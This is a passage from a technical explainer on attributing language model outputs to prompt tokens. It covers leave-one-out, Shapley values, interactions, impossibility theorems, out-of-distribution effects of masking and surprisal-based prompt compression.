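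$$S \text{ is sufficient if } |v(N) - v(S)| \le \varepsilon, \qquad S \text{ is necessary if } |v(N \setminus S) - v(\emptyset)| \le \varepsilon$$

So a sufficient set preserves the output on its own, and removing a necessary set takes the output back to where it would be with no words at all. (The paper fills the gaps with random replacements and averages the results, while we simply delete.)

| | Smallest sufficient sets | Smallest necessary sets |
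|---|---|---|
| "A dull, tedious film" | "dull"; "tedious" | "dull" and "tedious" together |
| "South Sudan" | "South" and "Sudan" together | "South"; "Sudan" |

Leave-one-out tests whether a single word is necessary. We can test whether it is sufficient by starting with neither word and adding one. Moehle, Boyd and Ang (2021), in *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value*, call this one-at-a-time attribution and compare it with leave-one-out as a way to divide a fund's performance among the decisions behind it. One-at-a-time attribution gives "dull" and "tedious" 0.90 each and "South" and "Sudan" 0 each, the reverse of the leave-one-out scores. Running both tests can therefore tell the prompts apart, but this takes about twice as many model runs.

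### Repeated evidence in real documents

Long documents often state the same fact more than once. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined questions about long PDFs, each with a marked passage or chart that holds the answer. For about 20% of the questions, the document also stated a required fact outside the marked evidence, for example in a sentence repeating a value from a chart. This was true of 14 of the 26 questions about financial reports. Human reviewers rechecked a sample and found copies that the original annotation had missed, which suggests the overall rate is nearer a third.

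The researchers then gave four models pages that contained at least one copy. When they covered the marked passage, 76% to 94% of the previously correct answers stayed correct. When they covered every copy they had found, only 20% to 53% did. Covering random lines of equal total area changed 4% to 10% of answers, so the amount of page covered doesn't explain the drop. Each model contributed only 25 to 32 correct answers, and the researchers chose documents with copies, so these percentages don't measure how often the problem arises in general. They also recorded only whether answers were correct, and an answer's probability can fall without the answer changing.

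One remedy is to delete all copies of a fact together, as a single feature. Yuan and colleagues automated this by having a model write down the fact, search for passages that might contain it and check each one. Covering the passages it accepted reduced the share of answers that survived to between 32% and 38% for three of the models, which was most of the reduction achieved with hand-marked copies. The check is needed because a figure such as "41%" can mean several unrelated things in one document. Covering every block that contained a matching string, without checking, hid three times as much of the page.

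Suppose passages A and B contain the same evidence. If covering either one alone doesn't change the answer but covering both does, we still can't tell whether the model used A, B or both.

### Sharing the credit with Shapley values

Suppose we start with neither word, add them one at a time and credit each with the change it makes. The credits now always add up to 0.90, but they depend on the order. In the review, the word we add first gets everything. In the South Sudan question, the word we add last does. To get the Shapley values, we average over both orders:

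| Order | "dull" | "tedious" | "South" | "Sudan" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dull" or "South" first | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| "tedious" or "Sudan" first | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

For *n* features, the Shapley value of feature *j* is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

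The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *j*. The Shapley score also depends on how we represent the missing features when we compute *v(S)*. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) say this choice is often the one that affects the score most.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley showed in 1953 that only this rule has four properties:

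- The scores add up to the total effect.
- Features that always contribute equally get equal scores.
- A feature that never changes anything gets zero.
- If the output is the sum of two quantities, each feature's score is the sum of its scores for those quantities.

Shapley values have good properties for dividing money. *MaxShapley* (2025) uses them to credit the sources behind an AI search engine's answers, and notes that leave-one-out gives too little credit to two sources with the same evidence.

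Shapley values are less helpful for learning how an answer depended on the prompt. "Dull" and "South" both score 0.45, but deleting "dull" has no effect, while deleting "South" ruins the answer. Someone shortening the prompt can safely drop one of the words in the review but neither of the words in the question, and the Shapley values don't show this.

The same problem occurs with more words. If any one of ten words is enough, the first word added in each order gets all the credit, and if the answer requires all ten, the last one does. Each word comes first as often as it comes last, so it scores 0.09 in either case. *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games* (Abe, 2026) discusses the general property that a voter's Shapley score is the same whether it measures the power to pass a proposal or to block one. For example, if any single committee member can pass a proposal, blocking it takes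 all of them.

Shapley values can also make heavily repeated evidence look unimportant. Suppose ten sentences state the same fact, any one of them is enough to raise the answer's probability by 0.80, and a formatting instruction always adds another 0.10. Each sentence scores 0.08, so the formatting instruction ranks first. Low scores for duplicates may be desirable when the scores determine payment. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) argues that they encourage people to write something new.

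Yuan and colleagues observed the same dilution with ContextCite, which fits a linear model to the results of many random deletions. When the input contained a copy of the marked passage, that passage scored about a third as high as an unrepeated one, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. All the copies together scored about as much as one unrepeated passage.

### What happened when researchers cloned the contributors

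*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) measured how duplication affects leave-one-out, using AI agents in place of words. Three agents worked independently on separate parts of each of 50 medical questions from the HealthBench benchmark, and a language model graded their combined answer against a list of criteria worth different numbers of points. The researchers graded every combination of agents and computed exact Shapley values as the reference. They then repeated the comparison with an identical clone of each agent, and also ran a version with four agents.

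| Setting | Kendall's tau with Shapley values | Total error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Three agents | 0.575 | 15.1 |
| Three agents, each with a clone | 0 | 21.2 |
| Four agents | 0.443 | 14.4 |
| Four agents, with duplication | 0 | 17.0 |

The fall to zero would happen with any perfect clones. Removing an agent doesn't change the grade while its clone remains, so every leave-one-out score is 0 and there is no ranking to compare.

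The 0.575 is more informative because it shows that leave-one-out differed from the Shapley values before any cloning. For one question, the three agents' Shapley values were 3, 11 and 0 points, while their leave-one-out scores were 0, 8 and 0. Those numbers fit a case where one agent could earn 6 points alone and another could earn 14, including the same 6. Leave-one-out gives neither agent credit for the 6 shared points, while the Shapley value gives each of them 3. Partial overlap is probably more common in ordinary prompts than exact duplication.

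### Reporting interactions or sufficient sets

We can distinguish the review from the South Sudan question by measuring how the two words interact:

$$I = v(\text{both}) - v(\text{first only}) - v(\text{second only}) + v(\text{neither})$$

For "dull" and "tedious", the interaction is 0.95 − 0.95 − 0.95 + 0.05 = −0.90, and for "South" and "Sudan" it is 0.95 − 0.05 − 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.90. A negative interaction means that the words' evidence overlaps, and a positive one means that the words add more together than the sum of what each adds alone.

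The sign is reliable only for pairs. With three words, the corresponding sum is 0.90 both when any one word is enough and when the answer requires all three. *A Coopetition Index for Coalitions in Simple Games* (2024) proposes a different index, designed to separate cooperation from competition in groups of any size.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score each word separately give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", which is odd for two negative words. An interaction score assigns the positive effect to the pair.

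Testing words in combination takes many more model runs than testing them one at a time. For a 20-word prompt, deleting every word and every pair of words takes 211 runs, about ten times as many as leave-one-out. Exact Shapley values or a complete list of interactions would require a run for every subset of the words, or about a million runs. Researchers can estimate Shapley values from a sample of subsets, but each sampled subset still requires a run.

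Kang and colleagues reduce the number of runs by assuming that only a few interactions are large, and by choosing which words to mask with techniques from error-correcting codes. This lets them handle inputs of around 1,000 features, but according to *ProxySPEX* (2025), finding interactions among up to five of 100 features still takes about 20,000 runs. That paper cuts the number roughly tenfold by using a pattern in language models. When several words interact, smaller groups of the same words usually interact too.

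An explanation that includes interactions between words can also be long. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) divides a model's confidence into effects that require several words together and effects that any one of several words can trigger. It reports that a prompt typically yields 50 to 150 effects in total.

A list of minimal sufficient sets is easier to read. For the review it would be "either 'dull' or 'tedious'", and for the question it would be "'South' and 'Sudan' together". *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) argues for reporting such sets directly, since a Shapley value only gives the average amount a feature adds to the sufficiency of other sets. However, *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that for neural networks even approximating the size of the smallest sufficient set is computationally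 intractable in general.

A faster alternative is to delete each word in turn and restore it only if the answer changes. This takes about one run per word, but it finds only one set, which may not be the smallest. The order of deletion affects which set we find, so if we try deleting "dull" before "tedious", we end up with "tedious".

Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, searched for minimal versions of the worked examples in prompts. They removed 65% of the characters on average while preserving the logical content of the output. Some of the removed text may have duplicated what they kept, so the result doesn't mean that 65% of the text was irrelevant.

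### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that scores from complete and linear methods can't reliably answer certain questions about a model. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a set of baseline inputs. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, the best-known method for computing Shapley scores.

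The questions are about what happens when one feature changes slightly. Suppose a bank's model looks only at income. It gives an applicant who earns £50,000 a 0.6 probability of approval, and gives the baseline, someone who earns £20,000, a probability of 0.2. Any complete method must give income a score of 0.4, whether the probability is still rising with income at £50,000 or peaked at £45,000 and is now falling. So the applicant couldn't tell from the score whether earning slightly more would help.

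The main theorem extends this to models with many features. Choose any two ways the output might behave near the input, such as rising and falling. Then any test that uses only the feature's scores must satisfy

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Here, sensitivity is the probability of detecting one behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the probability of not reporting it when the other behaviour is present. Both refer to the worst case among the possible models, where a coin flip does equally well.

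The theorem requires that the feature vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline include values outside the small range in question. The possible models must also include ones that combine either behaviour near the input with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this last condition, but linear models don't, and for linear models the scores do show how the output will change.

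A worst-case result doesn't show how the scores perform on models that people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with small neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients did much better than chance on some of the tabular datasets, but not on the image datasets.

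The theorem doesn't directly cover the Shapley values of "dull" and "South", because a word that we either keep or delete has only two states. The paper says its argument would extend to discrete features with more than a few values. Still, our two prompts show a similar failure, since their scores are identical but they respond in opposite ways to a deletion. The theorem also doesn't cover leave-one-out scores, because they aren't complete.

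Other papers sometimes misstate the result. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both completeness and linearity, but *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes the result as a proof that the two properties can't coexist. That paper's own theorem is about redundancy in the training data. If "dull" and "tedious" nearly always appear together, one training run may produce a model that relies mainly on "dull" and another a model that relies mainly on "tedious". No ranking can then match each model, stay the same across training runs and put every feature in order. Averaging the scores over many models makes the ranking stable but leaves the two words tied.

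Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem limits what we can infer from scores alone, so we can avoid that limit by stating the question precisely and running the model on the relevant inputs. In one of their examples, the question is whether changing a feature by up to 5% ever changes the output by more than 1%, assuming the output can't change faster than the input. For a single feature, each random trial has a 0.4 chance of detecting such a change under their formula, so five trials would detect it with probability 1 − 0.6⁵ = 0.92. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change at once, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten features.

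Questions about deleting particular words take far fewer model runs to answer. Two runs show whether deleting "dull" changes the probability of "negative", and a third shows whether deleting both "dull" and "tedious" changes it. A leave-one-out score is a direct test of this kind, if we read it as the effect of one deletion.

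## Can the probabilities be trusted once a token has been removed?

Deleting "dull" from "Spielberg directed this dull film" leaves an ordinary sentence, but deleting "this" leaves "Spielberg directed dull film", which few people would write. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution if it is unlike the model's training data. When deleting a word creates such an input, the probability of the answer may fall because the model has lost evidence, because it reacts to the odd text, or for both reasons.

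Some deletions damage a sentence more than others, which can distort the word ranking. "This" could score higher than a word with more bearing on the sentiment just because removing it breaks the grammar. If every deletion did the same damage, all the log-odds would shift by the same amount and the ranking would not change.

### A mask token the classifier never learned

Many researchers instead replace the word with a mask token, which keeps the sentence the same length. This can cause a worse problem, as *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) shows with a simple example. Suppose someone trains BERT to label single words from a sentiment dictionary as positive or negative. BERT's original training included mask tokens, but the dictionary contains none, so the classifier is never trained on what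 sentiment to predict for one. Yet every leave-one-out score depends on that prediction, because replacing the only word leaves just a mask.

Here are invented results for two copies of the classifier that differ only in the random seed, which sets the initial values of the new parameters and the order of the training data.

| | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "negative" for "dull" | 0.95 | 0.95 |
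| Probability of "positive" for "superb" | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Probability of "negative" for a mask | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Score of "dull" | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Score of "superb" | 0.85 | 0.15 |

The copies match on both words, but "dull" looks unimportant in one and very important in the other only because they treat a mask differently.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, illustrate the same problem with a brain scan. A classifier correctly detected a tumour, then changed its prediction to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant parts of the image, although the tumour was still visible. They measure this tilt, called missingness bias, by comparing how often the model predicts each class with and without the removals:

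$$\text{bias} = \sum_c q_c \log \frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

$p_c$ is the share of complete inputs that the model assigns to class *c*, and $q_c$ is the share it assigns to that class after random removals. A bias of zero means the class shares haven't changed. If a model labels half of complete reviews "negative" but 90% of reviews with missing words, the bias is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37.

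### Did the removal cause the change?

Earlier critics had objected that when performance drops after a removal, we can't tell whether lost information or unfamiliar input caused the drop. Hase and colleagues think this objection is too weak. They concede that for one particular trained model, the cause is clear, because replacing the features changed the prediction. Training on such inputs might have made the model react differently, but it would also have produced a different model.

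Their own argument concerns what people take a score to mean. They borrow the term "socially misaligned" from Jacovi and Goldberg for an explanation that communicates a different kind of information from the kind people expect. The argument has three steps:

1. People expect an importance score to reflect how the model has learned to treat a feature as evidence for or against an answer.
2. What a model learns comes from its training data. On out-of-distribution inputs it has no relevant data to draw on, so its predictions depend heavily on the random seed, the training settings and the designer's other choices.
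3. Scores computed from those predictions therefore reflect factors that people don't expect them to reflect.

The first step is an assumption about a typical reader, and it doesn't hold for everyone. An engineer may need to know how a deployed model will actually react to a form with a blank field, including any quirks due to the seed. For that engineer, the score of 0.05 for "dull" in copy A is correct, though it is misleading as a statement about what copy A learned from the dictionary.

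The second step is a matter of degree, because random seeds also affect predictions on ordinary inputs. One could test it by training several copies of a model with different seeds and measuring how much more their scores vary than their predictions on complete text. This is feasible for a small classifier but too expensive for a large language model.

### Confident answers to nonsense

A model's output can also change too little when a token is removed. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word from an input, stopping before the model's answer changed. This reduced one question about a passage on Nikola Tesla, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", to the single word "did". The model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

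Feng and colleagues shortened questions about passages and images to about two words on average, removing words only as long as the models' answers stayed the same. They then gave people examples that the models had answered correctly. With the shortened questions, human scores fell from 81 to 32 out of 100 on the passage questions and from 76 to 41 on the image questions.

Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, since ordinary training doesn't teach a model to assign low confidence to nonsense. But they removed words only from the question and left the passage intact. The passage says that Tesla used Astor's money for his Colorado Springs experiments, and it's reasonable to guess that a question might be about that. The model may have learned to answer from the passage with little use of the question.

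Another example from Feng and colleagues has the same ambiguity. The passage says where two football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, practised, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" They removed "Broncos" first, and the model's confidence barely changed. They argue that a low leave-one-out score for "Broncos" would correctly expose a fault in the model, because its answer should have depended on that word. This is a fair defence of the score as a measure of what the output depended on. However, they add that leave-one-out would miss faults that appear only after several words are removed. In another question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after they removed one other word.

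These models are from 2018 and are much weaker than current ones. When recent studies shorten prompts, the remaining text makes more sense. Alfageeh and colleagues shortened prompts for models of 8 to 72 billion parameters, and their worked examples kept mostly labels, constraints and logical expressions, while ordinary prose tended to disappear. *FrugalPrompt* (2025) found that most models performed as well on four tasks with 20% of the prompt removed. So current models often handle shortened text well. But these studies checked only the outputs, not the probabilities.

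### Which way of removing a token is safest?

Researchers have several ways to remove "dull" from the Spielberg review:

| Method | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Deletion | "Spielberg directed this film", with "film" one place earlier |
| Mask token | A special token in place of "dull" |
| Attention mask | The full sentence, but no other token can draw on "dull" |
| Zero vector | The full sentence, with the numbers representing "dull" set to zero |
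| Rewriting | A new word in place of "dull", chosen by another model |

*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) uses an attention mask instead of deleting tokens, because deletion shifts the positions of later tokens and may change how the text splits into tokens.

Hase and colleagues compared the first four methods, along with averaging over replacements, on BERT and RoBERTa classifiers. They removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured accuracy. Since every method removed the same share of tokens at random, they attributed differences in accuracy to how unfamiliar the altered inputs were. Attention masks and mask tokens did best. Deletion was up to 4.7 percentage points worse than attention masks for RoBERTa on movie reviews, and zero vectors were up to 10.5 points worse than mask tokens for BERT. Averaging over replacements was often more than 10 points worse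 than the best method, but the comparison was uneven because, to save computation, they used one random removal per input for averaging and a majority vote over ten for the other methods.

BERT and RoBERTa were trained to fill in masks, so text containing mask tokens at least partly resembles their training data. Most chatbots are autoregressive models, which are trained to predict the next token, and their training data may not have included any masks. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tested two versions of Gemma-2b, a small autoregressive model: one with extra training on the classification task and an off-the-shelf chat version. They replaced 10% to 50% of the tokens in movie-review sentences and counted a text as out-of-distribution if the model gave it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences.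 The ranges below cover three attribution methods for choosing the tokens and, in the first row, three rewriting models.

| Replacement | Out-of-distribution, fine-tuned model | Out-of-distribution, off-the-shelf model |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |
| Deletion | 0.3–2.3% | 20–81% |
| Attention mask | 0–0.1% | 63–81% |
| Mask token | 0–0.5% | 93–99% |
| Unknown-word token | 0.6–1.8% | 97–100% |

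The mask token was one of the two best choices for BERT but nearly the worst for the off-the-shelf model. This is evidence against the claim in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) that mask tokens add no out-of-distribution artifacts, which is its reason for using them in large language models.

Neither column directly measures whether the model's probabilities can be trusted. A text full of mask tokens is bound to be improbable to a model that was never trained on them, but the model's prediction of the sentiment might still be sensible. The low rates for the fine-tuned model may not mean that its probabilities are reliable, because fine-tuning may have made it worse at detecting odd text. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh cite evidence that fine-tuning erases some of the general knowledge of language that a model needs to do this. Leave-one-out also changes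 much less text than these tests did, so the problem should usually be milder for a single word in a long prompt.

The choice of removal method can also affect which attribution method looks best. For the fine-tuned model, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh got similar rankings of attribution methods however they replaced the tokens. For the off-the-shelf model, the rankings agreed well only among the three rewriting models. But *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that, on LLaMA and Qwen models, its own methods kept their ranking against competing ones under two of the simpler replacements, zero vectors and padding tokens. Shilpika and colleagues sensibly recommend comparing attribution methods only under identical removals.

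### Training the model on incomplete inputs

As a remedy, Hase and colleagues train the model on incomplete inputs as well as complete ones. For every training example, they add a copy that has the same label but keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. This raised accuracy on incomplete inputs by up to 22.9 percentage points and almost eliminated the differences between removal methods. Accuracy on complete inputs fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. The largest loss was about 1.5 points, on questions about medical evidence, and one dataset showed no loss.

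Retraining changed importance scores much more than it changed accuracy. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, Hase and colleagues used a random search to find the tokens whose removal most reduced the probability of the model's original answer. Removing them lowered that probability by an average of 56 percentage points in ordinary models and 32 in the retrained ones. They take this as evidence that unfamiliar inputs had inflated the larger figure. That is probably part of the explanation, but the retrained models had also been trained to answer from as little as 5% of the text. They may have learned to use scattered clues that the ordinary models did not use, in which case some of the difference reflects a real change in what the answers depended on.

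Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extend this training to every level of masking from 0% to 100%. They leave half of each batch unmasked so that the model still learns to handle normal text. On 16 datasets, they report no loss of accuracy on unmasked inputs, although training took longer and was sometimes unstable on two artificial tasks.

They also tested the models on fully masked text, which reveals only its length. A model should do at least as well on this text as always guessing the most common class. Ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa models did worse, but the models trained with masks met this standard. In a statistical test of the models' internal activations, masked inputs consistently resembled familiar ones only after training with masks. However, failing to detect a difference in such a test doesn't prove that there isn't one.

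Retraining solves the problem only if people then use the retrained model. If a hospital keeps its old classifier and retrains a copy to explain it, the scores describe the copy rather than the classifier that makes the decisions.

Retraining also requires deciding what a model should predict when evidence is missing, and two reasonable rules can give the same word different scores. Suppose 70% of training reviews are positive, and a model gives the one-word review "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive. Training on masked reviews with their original labels pushes the prediction for a lone mask towards 0.70, and the score for "superb" towards 0.25. Feng and colleagues instead trained their models to be as uncertain as possible on the nonsense inputs, which lengthened the reduced passage questions from 2.3 words to 5.0 with no loss of accuracy. Applied to a lone mask, that training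 would push the prediction towards 0.50 and the score towards 0.45.

If masked reviews keep their original labels in training, the ideal prediction for a masked review is the probability of the label given the words still visible. Averaging over everything that might fill the gap gives the same kind of quantity, so both methods miss the importance of words that are predictable from the rest of the review. Training on masks therefore lets us measure the effect of not knowing a word rather than the effect of its absence.

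Sridhar and colleagues offer a remedy that takes less computation than retraining. They leave the model unchanged and correct its logits. If *z* is the list of logits for an incomplete input, they replace it with $Wz + b$, choosing *W* and *b* so that the corrected predictions match the model's predictions on complete inputs as closely as possible. With two classes, *W* and *b* contain only six numbers in total. On medical images, text and tables, this correction often reduced missingness bias more than retraining did. The text experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

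This correction removes an overall tilt towards one class. If it amounts to a constant shift in the log-odds, it can fix the size and sign of leave-one-out scores but not their order, so it can't correct for one deletion breaking the grammar when another doesn't. Low missingness bias is also a better goal when most of the input remains than when little is left. If 60% of reviews are positive, a sensible model predicts "positive" for every empty review, which passes Madsen, Reddy and Chandar's check. But the bias is then ln(1/0.6) = 0.51, higher than in the example where the model was clearly tilted.

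### Rewriting the text instead

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh avoid strange inputs by having a second model, the editor, rewrite the important words. The procedure has four steps:

1. An attribution method ranks the tokens by how much they favoured the model's answer over its second choice.
2. The researchers mask the top 10% of tokens.
3. The editor fills the gaps with text meant to make the second choice win.
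4. If the answer doesn't change, they mask another 10% and try again, up to 50%.

One evaluation treats an attribution method as more faithful if an editor that rewrites the text needs to change fewer tokens. The rewritten texts were mostly in-distribution, even for an off-the-shelf model.

But the new words also affect the probability. Suppose a model gives "Spielberg directed this dull film" a 0.95 probability of being negative. Deleting "dull" lowers this to 0.60, and changing "dull" to "delightful" lowers it to 0.05. If we trust the probability after deletion, losing "dull" accounts for only 0.35 of the total fall of 0.90, and adding "delightful" accounts for the other 0.55. A neutral word could therefore look important because the editor replaced it with strong praise.

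The editor might also change the answer by exploiting a flaw in the model, such as by inserting "Spielberg" if the model treats that name as praise. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge this risk, and note that rewriting long texts takes a lot of computation and that they tested only classification. Rewriting suits questions about alternatives, such as why the model chose "negative" rather than "positive", but it is less suitable for measuring how much evidence the original word supplied.

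### Counting only removals the model can handle

In 2026, Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs proposed building this requirement into the definition of faithfulness. Under their definition, attribution scores are faithful only for a stated set of changes to the input, and only if they meet two conditions:

- **Agreement:** the scores predict how much each change will affect the output, within a stated tolerance.
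- **Validity:** the model's training covered inputs altered in that way.

Leave-one-out scores meet the first condition for single removals, because each score is the measured effect of one removal. They can fail it when two words are removed together. In the previous section, "dull" and "tedious" each scored zero, even though deleting both changed the answer.

To meet the second condition, Guide Labs built Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model. It is trained to recover masked tokens from partly masked text, so it learns to treat a mask as missing information. This avoids retraining a copy of the model just to explain it, but doesn't help explain an existing autoregressive model. Training on masked text also doesn't guarantee a sensible answer to every masked prompt, so the first condition still needs testing.

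The second condition needn't rule out deletion in ordinary chatbots. Their training data contains plenty of sentences like "Spielberg directed this film", so deleting "dull" produces familiar text, while deleting "this" may not. We therefore have to judge each deletion's validity separately. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's threshold could serve as a rough screen. If a deletion makes the remaining prompt less probable than 99% of ordinary prompts of the same kind, we should check the deletion's score with a different method of removal.

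## Does a token matter more because the model found it improbable?

Surprisal avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs because it doesn't require removing anything. One run of the model on the intact text gives every token's surprisal. Some papers report a token's perplexity instead, which is 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave it. Both rise as *p* falls, so they rank tokens in the same order.

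Researchers use these scores mainly to shorten text. Long prompts take time and money, and so do the reasoning traces that many models write before they answer. Shortening them requires choosing which tokens to drop, and surprisal can guide that choice with little compute.

### Deleting the predictable words

Selective Context, a 2023 method, uses a small language model to score how predictable each token or sentence of a prompt is, then deletes the most predictable ones. *The Perplexity Paradox* (Johnson, 2026) reports that this halved prompt length with little loss on question answering. LLMLingua, also from 2023, deletes predictable tokens too, and it cut some prompts to a twentieth of their length while keeping reasonable performance.

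Here are invented probabilities for the Spielberg review:

| Word | Probability given the earlier words | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Spielberg | 0.0001 | 9.2 |
| directed | 0.05 | 3.0 |
| this | 0.10 | 2.3 |
| dull | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| film | 0.40 | 0.9 |

A compressor that keeps three of the five words would produce "Spielberg directed dull", which is enough to tell that the review is negative. If we instead wanted to know whether the review was about a film or a play, we would need "film", but the scores would be the same and the compressor would still drop that word first. Surprisal can't reflect the question unless we put the question before the review in the scoring model's input.

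### From hard to predict to needed for the task

The argument for deleting predictable words is that a token adds little information if a model could have predicted it from the earlier text, so a model reading the shortened version doesn't need it. To treat improbable tokens as important, we must also assume that the task requires the information they add.

The second step fails for some repeated numbers. In the problem "The top shelf holds 15 books. The bottom shelf also holds 15 books. How many books are there?", a model might give the second "15" a probability of 0.9, for a surprisal of only 0.1. Deleting that "15" turns the second sentence into "The bottom shelf also holds books", so the answer of 30 no longer follows.

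Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2025) report a similar error in *Not All Tokens Are What You Need In Thinking*, where they compressed reasoning traces about mathematics. When an off-the-shelf model scored the tokens, the compressor removed the 3 from "1/3", leaving "When 1/ the was completed". It also removed the variable *v*, which stood for the speed of a river in later equations. They found that off-the-shelf models tend to discard numbers and symbols that are common but essential.

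The assumption that improbable tokens matter more fails for rare names. In "Xanthippe has 15 books and buys 4 more. How many does she have?", the name is probably the most surprising word, but changing it to "Anna" leaves the answer at 19. If the question were "Who has the books?", the name would be essential, though its surprisal would be the same.

A word's Probabilistic Attribution score can be no higher than a kind of surprisal computed from the words on both sides of it, rather than only the earlier ones. The score may be far lower, and it is about zero for "Xanthippe" in the arithmetic problem.

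The second "15" has a limit of about 0.1, but deleting it makes the answer wrong because nothing in the shortened prompt shows that a number is missing.

### Why LLMLingua-2 gave up surprisal

LLMLingua-2, a 2024 successor to LLMLingua, replaced surprisal with a trained classifier. According to *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2026), LLMLingua-2's developers had two objections to surprisal. One is that it often underrates tokens near the end of a sentence, because the model has more context to predict them from. This is why "film" scored so low in the table. But the main fact in a sentence can come at the end, as in "The total cost came to £15".

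The other objection is that these language models process text only from left to right, so nothing later in the prompt can change a token's score. In the bookshelf problem, the model scores the first "15" before it reaches the request for a total.

LLMLingua-2 addresses the reading direction by using a classifier like BERT, which reads in both directions. The classifier learned to predict which tokens GPT-4 had labelled important. A high score now means that GPT-4 would probably have called the token important, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness, with GPT-4 as the judge instead of a person. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) makes the related criticism that the rankings depend on the scorer's training rather than on the model that will use the text.

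Zhou and colleagues use the classifier to pick the top 20% of tokens in each reasoning step, then train a model to write out only those tokens and do the rest of the reasoning in its internal states.

### Does surprisal undervalue numbers?

Johnson argues that a compressor using perplexity keeps the right tokens in code but the wrong ones in mathematics. A model trained mostly on ordinary prose assigns a low probability to Python keywords such as "def", so the compressor keeps them. In "The farmer has 15 apples", the model assigns a high probability to a number after "has", so the compressor deletes the "15".

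The second half of this argument conflates predicting that a number will come next with predicting which number. A model may well assign a high probability to some number following "The farmer has", but that text gives little basis for predicting 15. If the model gives numbers a total probability of 0.8 and "15" gets one-twentieth of that, then "15" has a probability of 0.04 and a surprisal of 3.2. We should expect low surprisal mainly for numbers that the model can copy or calculate from earlier text.

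To test the idea, Johnson measured the perplexity of 723 tokens from code and reasoning prompts and sorted them by type. The table shows four of the types. The last column is calculated from the other three, using the fact that the largest value in a group is at least the sum of the squared values divided by the sum of the values.

| Token type | Mean perplexity | Standard deviation | Tokens | Least possible share of the total from one token |
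|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python keywords | 928,636 | 6,108,486 | 46 | 94% |
| Content words | 11,697 | 108,283 | 105 | 82% |
| Numbers | 9,195 | 58,973 | 54 | 77% |
| Words such as "the" and "is" | 1,652 | 7,005 | 36 | 51% |

In the main results, Python keywords had 79 times the perplexity of content words, while numbers had 21% less. However, a single extreme token accounts for most of the total in each of these groups. The gap between numbers and content words is about 2,500, with a standard error of about 13,000, so it is essentially no evidence that numbers are more predictable. The averages also mix code with reasoning prompts, although the claim is about numbers in mathematics. Comparing medians or average surprisals within the mathematics prompts would be a much better test.

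The study's compression results do differ between tasks. In 600 trials with prompts of matched length, keeping 30% of the tokens gave an average quality score of 0.70 for code and 0.10 for step-by-step reasoning. With half the tokens kept, the scores were 0.95 and 0.88, and at 60% both were close to 1. But compression hurt code much more in another test, on basic Python problems. The share of solutions that passed fell from 55% with full prompts to 32% when 60% of the tokens were kept, and to 4% when 30% were kept.

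Johnson also restored the function signature, the line that gives a function's name and inputs, to compressed code prompts. This raised the pass rate from 5% to 39% and reduced undefined-name errors from 86% to 6%. The signatures clearly mattered, but the compressor had removed them, which fits poorly with the proposed explanation that compressors keep code syntax because it is surprising. Nobody ran the corresponding experiment of restoring numbers to mathematics prompts.

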